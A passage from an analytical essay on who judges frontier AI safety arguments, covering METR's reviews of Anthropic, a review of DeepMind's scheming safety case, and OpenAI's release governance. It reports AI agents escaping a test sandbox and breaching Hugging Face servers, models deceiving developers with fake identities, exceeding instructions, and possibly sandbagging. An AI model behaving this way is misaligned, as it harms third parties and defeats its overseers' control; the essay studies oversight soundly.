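METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, explaining the missing answer and describing the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. Neither correction would strengthen the evidence, and four significant issues remained in the updated review. As before, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

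### Agreeing with the conclusion

A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate for all three reviews, but METR's opinion of the reasoning varied much more:

| Anthropic's argument | Did METR agree that the risk was low? | Did METR find the argument adequate? | How long after release did METR finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Yes | Mostly | About five months after Opus 4 |
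| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Yes | In part, with several weak claims | Weeks |
| Section on automated research | Yes | No | Months |

If the developer has the burden of proof, the reviewer's opinion of the argument matters more than the reviewer's own estimate of the risk, because a flawed argument can reach the right conclusion without proving it. Under a rule that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it, a judge who had only Anthropic's section on automated research should have refused the release, even though METR believes the model was safe in this respect.

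METR also said of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible reasoning about a released model, but no developer could offer such evidence beforehand to justify a general release. We therefore can't tell from the three reviews whether METR would have found the evidence sufficient on launch day.

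METR also accepted weak arguments about Opus 4 partly because the model could do so little. A reviewer of a much more capable model would have to ask for better evidence or give a less reassuring verdict.

### More access and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic changed the arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person team had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

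The older terms were very different. Before the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had agreed to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still had a veto, which it did not use.

The first results of deeper access appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding is more awkward for Anthropic than a complaint about a survey, because the company set the threshold itself.

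On the same day, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

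Anthropic's reason is fair, since a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if others obtained it. But when reviewers get deeper access, they learn more and the public has to take more of the argument on their word. In 2025, the redactions were small, and an outsider could follow most of the argument.

Even so, outsiders can sometimes draw conclusions from a redacted study. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted study, read the public version alongside Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

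If the public has to trust the reviewer, the reviewer's independence matters. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

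METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a reviewer that approved whatever Anthropic sent it would be unlikely to do. But in the three reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, METR never told the public that a model was too dangerous, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to veto a seriously damaging verdict.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions are useful, but an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to unreleased models and internal data. That access is scarce, the evaluator's influence comes largely from having it, and the developer can decline to renew it.

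### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can avoid this dependence by working from published documents, as one group did with a safety case from Google DeepMind. Phuong and colleagues, who published the case in 2025, argue that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro tried, it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

The argument's first premise is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled people and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. The second premise, based on tests on simplified tasks, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming.

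In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. The reviewers had little contact with the company. Someone at DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

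The reviewers disputed the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change that nobody was hiding got past ordinary controls and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

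The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because DeepMind's paper didn't. Both events were accidents, so they don't show how often a model could cause such harm on purpose, but they are evidence that ordinary oversight can fail against a person with no special skill at hiding, contrary to an assumption in DeepMind's argument.

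The reviewers judged the test results separately from this assumption. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak support to the claim that matters, that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

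Other findings concerned what the paper left out:

- DeepMind wrote that the argument covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It listed weaknesses in its own argument without measuring the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.
- It did not specify what would make the argument expire, although developers work to improve some of the very abilities that the model supposedly lacked.

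Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of the criticism is harsh, since a research paper need not include a full hazard analysis. The reviewers praised the paper for being unusually open about its structure and possible weaknesses, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

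The DeepMind reviewers didn't have to worry about a veto, but they also couldn't ask many questions. When METR noticed a gap in Anthropic's report, it could often find out whether Anthropic had omitted the work or never done it. The DeepMind reviewers could seldom tell, and spent part of their time reconstructing analyses that might already have existed inside the company. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

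### How much depends on the choice of reviewer

A test of judgement on AI safety research suggests that competent reviewers would often reach different verdicts, so the choice of reviewer matters. In "TASTE", published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 pairs of research proposals that experts had compared. They estimated that a person would agree with the experts' choices 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

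Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A reviewer short of time therefore can't simply hand this kind of judgement to an AI model. Choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from finding the flaw in a safety case, though both require judging which evidence should change one's mind.

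If experts disagree, a developer can gain a lot by picking among them. Suppose each qualified reviewer has a 23% chance of approving a bad argument, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that has to accept the first reviewer's verdict gets the bad argument approved 23% of the time. If it can quietly consult five reviewers and publish the most favourable review, its chance rises to 1 − 0.77^5, or about 73%, even if all five are honest.

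### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own checkers comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment on this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they kept about half of 473 plants under the old rules for two years and made several changes at once for the other 233. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Technicians remeasured the same pollution at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings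 were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The researchers had the pollution measured again and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

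Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. Hiring auditors who were more honest would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved, because an auditor who reported the truth about a plant under the old system risked losing that customer.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But evaluators can have a reason to be lenient even with that restriction, as auditors in Gujarat did when they wanted a plant owner to hire them again the next year. The same problem could arise with Illinois's annual audits if developers choose the auditors.

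The experiment's lessons apply only partly to AI. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same gas, so a false reading is fairly easy to expose. Nobody can measure the true risk of a frontier model this way, and two honest reviewers may disagree about it. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to make a difference. Very few organisations can review a frontier model. If there are only three, and all of them want to keep good relations with the same few companies, assigning one at random might change little.

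The researchers also changed several things at once, so their main result doesn't show how much each contributed. Copying only the cheapest part, such as a common fund, may not produce the same improvement.

Repeat checks could still work for the factual parts of a safety argument, such as how many employees answered a question, whether training penalised certain reasoning, and how many test runs the developer discarded. A second team could trace a random sample of these claims back to the original records, which would have caught the miscounted survey answer. Deciding whether a 16-person survey is good enough evidence would still take judgement, and it would help to have several reviewers write their opinions separately before comparing them.

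If a common fund paid reviewers and an outside body assigned them, a reviewer's future access would also depend less on its verdict. Developers could still redact dangerous or commercially sensitive details, as long as reviewers could always disclose that something was missing and whether their verdict depended on it. A veto over the whole review goes much further than confidentiality requires, because it lets a company withhold an opinion that contains no secrets.

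Reviewers would also need to start earlier. METR took two weeks to draft its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, and a single round of the DeepMind review took three months. If the developer waits until a model is finished to start the review, even a two-week review delays the launch, and any experiments the reviewers ask for delay it further. Reviewers who began during training could ask for those experiments while the developer still had time to run them.

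## When the developer accepts its own argument

Even a reviewer who starts early and finds a serious gap can only give advice. In the United States, the company that wrote the argument also decides whether it is strong enough to justify releasing the model.

### A burden owed to oneself

A company that accepts its own argument has to persuade only itself. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe and releases the model if the estimate is below the highest chance it will accept. Announcing that it bears the burden of proof changes neither the estimate nor the limit.

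Suppose a safe release is worth B to the decision-maker and a catastrophe would cost it L. If the chance of a catastrophe is p, a release is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, and holding the model back is worth nothing. A release therefore pays whenever

p < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 999, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The formula doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof. Uncertainty about p doesn't make the burden matter either, because a decision-maker who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.02% or 4% can use the average, about 2%.

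Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on people outside the company. If the company bears 1% of the loss, its own L is 9.99 and its limit rises to 1/10.99, or about 9%. It would accept roughly 90 times as much risk as a decision-maker who bore the full loss, even if both agreed on how dangerous the model was.

The yearly risk from the imaginary model C could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50. Under a show-safe-first rule, an outside judge with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would hold it back. The company's limit is about 1 in 11, so even the worst estimate is well within it. The company can sincerely report that it has shown the model to be safe enough, and it would release model C whichever rule it claimed to follow.

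The company doesn't get all the benefits of a release either. Customers get some of them, and so do people whose diseases the model helps to cure. What matters is how the company's share of the benefit compares with its share of the loss:

| Company's share of the benefit | Company's share of the loss | Highest chance of catastrophe it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% |
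| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |

In the last row the company is more cautious than society would want. That can happen with a product like a vaccine, whose maker collects little of the vaccine's value to the public. For a frontier model and a very large catastrophe, the middle rows are more likely, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a release, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. With only $100 billion to lose, the company has a limit of about 1%. If it had to pay for all the damage, its limit would be about 0.01%. Making developers legally liable for harm, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, lowers a company's limit only until the damages exceed what the company can pay.

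### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a company must release the model now or never, but a company can usually wait. Suppose a delay loses 5% of the benefit and allows a test that reveals for certain whether the model would cause a catastrophe. The company that bears 1% of the loss does better by waiting whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.5%, though it would accept a 9% chance if it had to decide today. A selfish company can therefore be fairly careful when tests are good and waiting loses little of the benefit. A race with rivals makes it less careful because each week of delay loses more.

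A developer also loses reputation and business when its model lies to customers or deletes their files, and it bears nearly all of that loss itself. It therefore has a strong reason to fix faults that many users will notice, but a much weaker reason to look for a fault that might kill a million people once in 500 years.

The people at a company can also bring its limit closer to society's. Executives have consciences and families, and would have to live with the aftermath of a catastrophe like everyone else. Researchers can refuse to work on a release, resign, or talk to journalists. A founder who started the company because of these dangers may care about the full loss. The effect depends on who works there and what happens to them when they object.

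The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker. But the team that trained a model can bear a real burden of proof towards a colleague who decides whether to release it, if that colleague has different incentives from the team and is free to refuse.

### OpenAI's approval process

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

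The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision on whether to accept the residual risk. If the advisory group wants to hold a model back and leadership wants to release it, the model is released unless the group persuades leadership or the committee steps in.

OpenAI's committee has the best claim to independence. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the change, reviewed those conditions a year later. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' gains.

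In the formula, that condition requires the directors to use the 0.1% limit and ignore the 9% limit. It is an unusually direct attempt to correct for a company's private stakes. There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. He said the company had not resisted.

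The advocacy groups still doubt that the committee can do the job. Its members are part-time, and the groups found no public sign that it had its own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly all the people overseeing the business also help run it. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its powers. A committee in this position depends on the company for its information. The two delays are hard to assess without knowing which models they concerned or what worried the committee.

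There has also been a dispute about the people who produce the evidence. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement, and under either one, the people who assess the risks answer to the same chief executive as those who decide whether to accept them.

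### The Hugging Face incident

A decision about release can come too late. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet released all the models involved, so no release decision could have prevented the attack.

Not For Private Gain lists several moments when OpenAI could have stopped the tests. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. After the break-in, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

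Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about weak security months earlier, according to a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the account is right, the executives made the choice the formula predicts, since a delay would have cost OpenAI money and most of the harm fell on another company.

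### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that move the argument earlier, to training. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard.

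The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn published a detailed summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The process works roughly like this:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it will keep the model's aims on track, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
2. A different employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
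3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true.
5. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

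OpenAI makes the senior leader in charge of a run personally responsible for its safety case and counts this in performance reviews. It was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

This rule requires a team inside the company to show safety first, and it answers several of the complaints about safety cases. The team writes its argument before the danger exists. A dissent report assigns someone the job that Hawkins wanted safety case authors to do themselves. The report is also harder to ignore than an objection in a meeting, because the team has to reply to it.

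The individual vetoes matter most. Suppose the three leaders would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 9%, 5% and 0.5%. A majority vote would let the run go ahead at any risk up to 5%, but individual vetoes lower the limit to 0.5%, the most that the most cautious leader would accept. If the company replaces that leader with someone whose limit is 3%, the effective limit rises sixfold, even though the written rule stays the same.

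The vetoes also protect less well against a mistake that all three leaders share. If each has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they all rely on a briefing that omits the flaw, three vetoes add very little protection. The dissent report is supposed to catch shared mistakes like this, which depends heavily on how free its author feels to disagree.

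### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what users had asked it to do.

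OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest recent evidence that a company can choose not to release its own model. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have ordered it to, and the timing was bad for the company because its annual developer conference began the next day. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A company that cared only about next quarter's results might well have released the model with a warning.

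OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it would have by cancelling a whole generation of models. It said it would keep the underlying base model and work on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the formula's terms, the loss was a delay of several weeks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the faults, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The episode is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular, well-behaved model that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic.

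It is also unclear where "the bar" was. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release that model and reject its successor, but without a published limit, outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to both.

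Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Competitors might use the delay to get ahead, and the companies furthest behind have the strongest reason to ignore a warning. One reader answered that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, which is close to the legal position in the United States. But Jackson worries about the opposite decision, in which a company sees similar test results and releases its model.

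OpenAI's process has become stricter since then. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that tougher requirements were slowing its releases.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on keeping models' reasoning readable to people.

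OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say the story damaged their own work. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Korbak said separately that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. They say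 Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with other companies, and that board members and executives knew about the work. They also say Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

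Balesni went further and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The public evidence doesn't settle this. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, and it may be unable to publish the evidence. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they also have a stake in the dispute.

The dismissals could discourage other OpenAI employees from talking to outsiders, whether or not they were justified. Whoever has to write the next dissent report now knows that three safety researchers lost their jobs over their handling of sensitive information, and that at least one of them says he was following the rules at the time. An employee who can't tell which outside contacts the company allows is safest having fewer of them. The letter asks OpenAI to write down clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations,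 which would help even if every dismissal was justified.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They feared the company might use the dismissals as a reason to limit METR's work.

### Anthropic's affirmative case

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written duty that closely resembled a show-safe-first rule. Once a model reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, meaning it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to produce what it called an affirmative case. According to the wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the case had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how Anthropic had reduced them "to acceptable levels".

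Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out this policy, decided whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the affirmative case was good enough. The first decision was just as important as the second, because Anthropic owed no affirmative case for a model it judged to be below the threshold.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

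To its credit, Anthropic published the report although its policy did not require it, and the report covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered. But if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed and then failed to argue convincingly that the risks were acceptable, it would have broken its own policy by carrying on as before. Weaknesses in a voluntary report had no such consequence, and METR did find parts of this one weak.

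Anthropic had handled doubt differently with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons. With Opus 4.6, it also found the threshold hard to rule out but decided that the model was below it. The difference may be due to the evidence on the two models. It may also be due to the difficulty of taking precautions, since classifiers and better security were ready for Opus 4, while nobody knew how to write a fully convincing case about a model's aims.

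### The rewrite of February 24

Two weeks after the statement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the requirement to make a strong argument about misalignment into the recommendations. It now thinks all leading developers should meet this requirement, but no longer promises to meet it alone.

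In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. It now issues roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In legal terms, its burden of production grew while its burden of persuasion shrank. Outsiders get more evidence, more often and about more models, but Anthropic has given up a condition that could have stopped it.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it. He argued, among other things, that a company will be tempted not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would have severe consequences. Even if nobody lies, staff will look harder for reasons to conclude that the model is below the threshold when they know the opposite finding could halt the company's main product.

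A small calculation shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose that a company would eventually lose 30 units, through harm to itself and lost trust, if its model crossed a threshold and it failed to declare this. If declaring means only adding some safeguards, at a loss of 3 units, the company comes out ahead by declaring whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 10%. If declaring means it has to stop selling the model, at a loss of 20 units, that chance must exceed 67%. The stricter the consequence, the more evidence of danger the company wants before it declares. A duty that looks like a requirement to show safety before release can therefore turn back into permission to release unless the model is shown to be dangerous, at the earlier step where the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

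Karnofsky makes a strong point about rules that companies enforce on themselves. The Opus 4.6 statement fits it but doesn't prove that the burden of complying influenced the decision. The point supports two remedies. Anthropic chose to make the consequence less burdensome, which should make its risk reports more candid and give the public better information about a dangerous model. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone else decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, which would also have preserved the possibility of stopping a dangerous model.

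### Who approves the risk reports

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required external review only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic said at the time that these did not yet apply to its models.

Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, 2026, strengthened the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board. The Trust can now request an external review of a risk report. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly.

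These powers are useful, but none of the three lets the Trust reject a risk report or stop a release, and the first works only if the trustees know enough to ask. The trustees' approval of reviewers addresses the worry that a developer will pick the most lenient expert, because the trustees gain nothing from a favourable verdict. METR, an outside reviewer, examined the August 2026 report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

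Employees are another possible check. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations and protecting those who report them. It gives staff more channels, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, so they don't have to choose between staying silent and making a formal accusation. The dismissed OpenAI researchers wanted roughly this kind of clarity.

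### When competitors do less

Both companies have also written that they may lower their own requirements if others are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

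Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through 1% of dangerous requests and a rival's let through 20%. Under this clause, OpenAI might relax its safeguards to let through 10% and still be much more protective than the rival. Two companies with the same clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the least careful developer, which may have no such clause, affects how careful the others need to be.

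Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision with different conditions. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate it. Version 3.0 made dependence on competitors a general part of the policy rather than an emergency exception, and its strictest requirements apply only if the industry adopts them together.

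The reasoning is sound for a single company. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month regardless, a company that holds its own model back delays the danger by a month at most, and loses customers and influence. But every company can reason this way. Three developers might each be willing to stop if the other two did, yet all carry on because none can rely on the others.

These clauses also change the burden of proof, because the developer has to show only that it is no worse than the alternative, and the developer itself judges how bad the alternative is. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm rigorously what the other company has done, but OpenAI has limited knowledge of a competitor's safeguards and an interest in thinking them poor.

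### Changing the rule

A company that accepts its own argument usually also writes the rule the argument has to satisfy. Between September 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect, four of them within about three months in 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. The company publishes each version, usually with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow them.

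Some of the changes came at convenient moments. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard for that level. Anthropic had already been exempt from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders.

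Both changes may have been right, since rushed tests are worse than slower ones and hardly any company could stop a skilled insider. An outside judge might have agreed to both, but Anthropic would have had to ask before changing the rules. Without such a judge, it only had to explain the changes afterwards.

OpenAI had the opposite problem, a rule that it didn't update in time. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI made a preliminary finding that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, but it had never written the standard. The company paused some of its work and announced that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring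 added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it needed them and had still not updated the framework by September. The pause and the extra monitoring were real burdens, and OpenAI accepted them without being ordered to. Still, the rule made the pause easy to end, because it required OpenAI to stop only until adequate safeguards were specified, and OpenAI was the one specifying them.

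The formula shows how much a company must stand to lose by changing a promise before the promise restrains it. The developer in the earlier example gets the full benefit of 1 and bears 1% of the loss. If it has promised to keep the risk below 0.1%, but changing that promise would lose it a fifth of the benefit through bad press and departing staff, it will still release a model with a risk of up to about 7%. To hold it to 0.1%, changing the promise would have to lose it about 99% of the benefit.

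California's law does much more to deter a developer from breaking its published framework than from changing it. OpenAI lets its safety leaders, lawyers and executives propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with the law. Its legal department runs the process, and the Safety and Security Committee receives important changes "for oversight". OpenAI says this framework covers its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model with Critical abilities. OpenAI could therefore abandon that promise without breaking the framework that California can enforce.

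## When an outside body must accept the argument

In several industries the company bears the burden of proof, but whom it has to persuade varies. Under American food law, a company may accept its own argument that an ingredient is safe. A British oil platform cannot operate until a regulator accepts the argument that it is safe. The European Union's rules for frontier models, which the European Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026, fall between these two.

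### Food ingredients in the United States

Since 1958, a company that wants to add a new substance to food has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress made an exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or GRAS, which covered common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. The FDA has interpreted the exception as letting companies decide for themselves whether a substance qualifies. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) explains that companies also use the exception for novel chemicals.

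The company first gathers evidence about the ingredient and how people will consume it. Then an employee, a consultant, or a panel of experts picked by the company or its consultant concludes that this use is safe. The company can then start selling the ingredient without telling the FDA, and researchers estimate that companies have done so with about 1,000 substances.

A company can choose to notify the FDA. If the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has "no questions", which is an opinion and not an approval. If it thinks the company hasn't made its case, it replies that there is no basis for the company's conclusion. A company that doesn't want to answer the FDA's questions can ask it to stop the review, and may still sell the ingredient.

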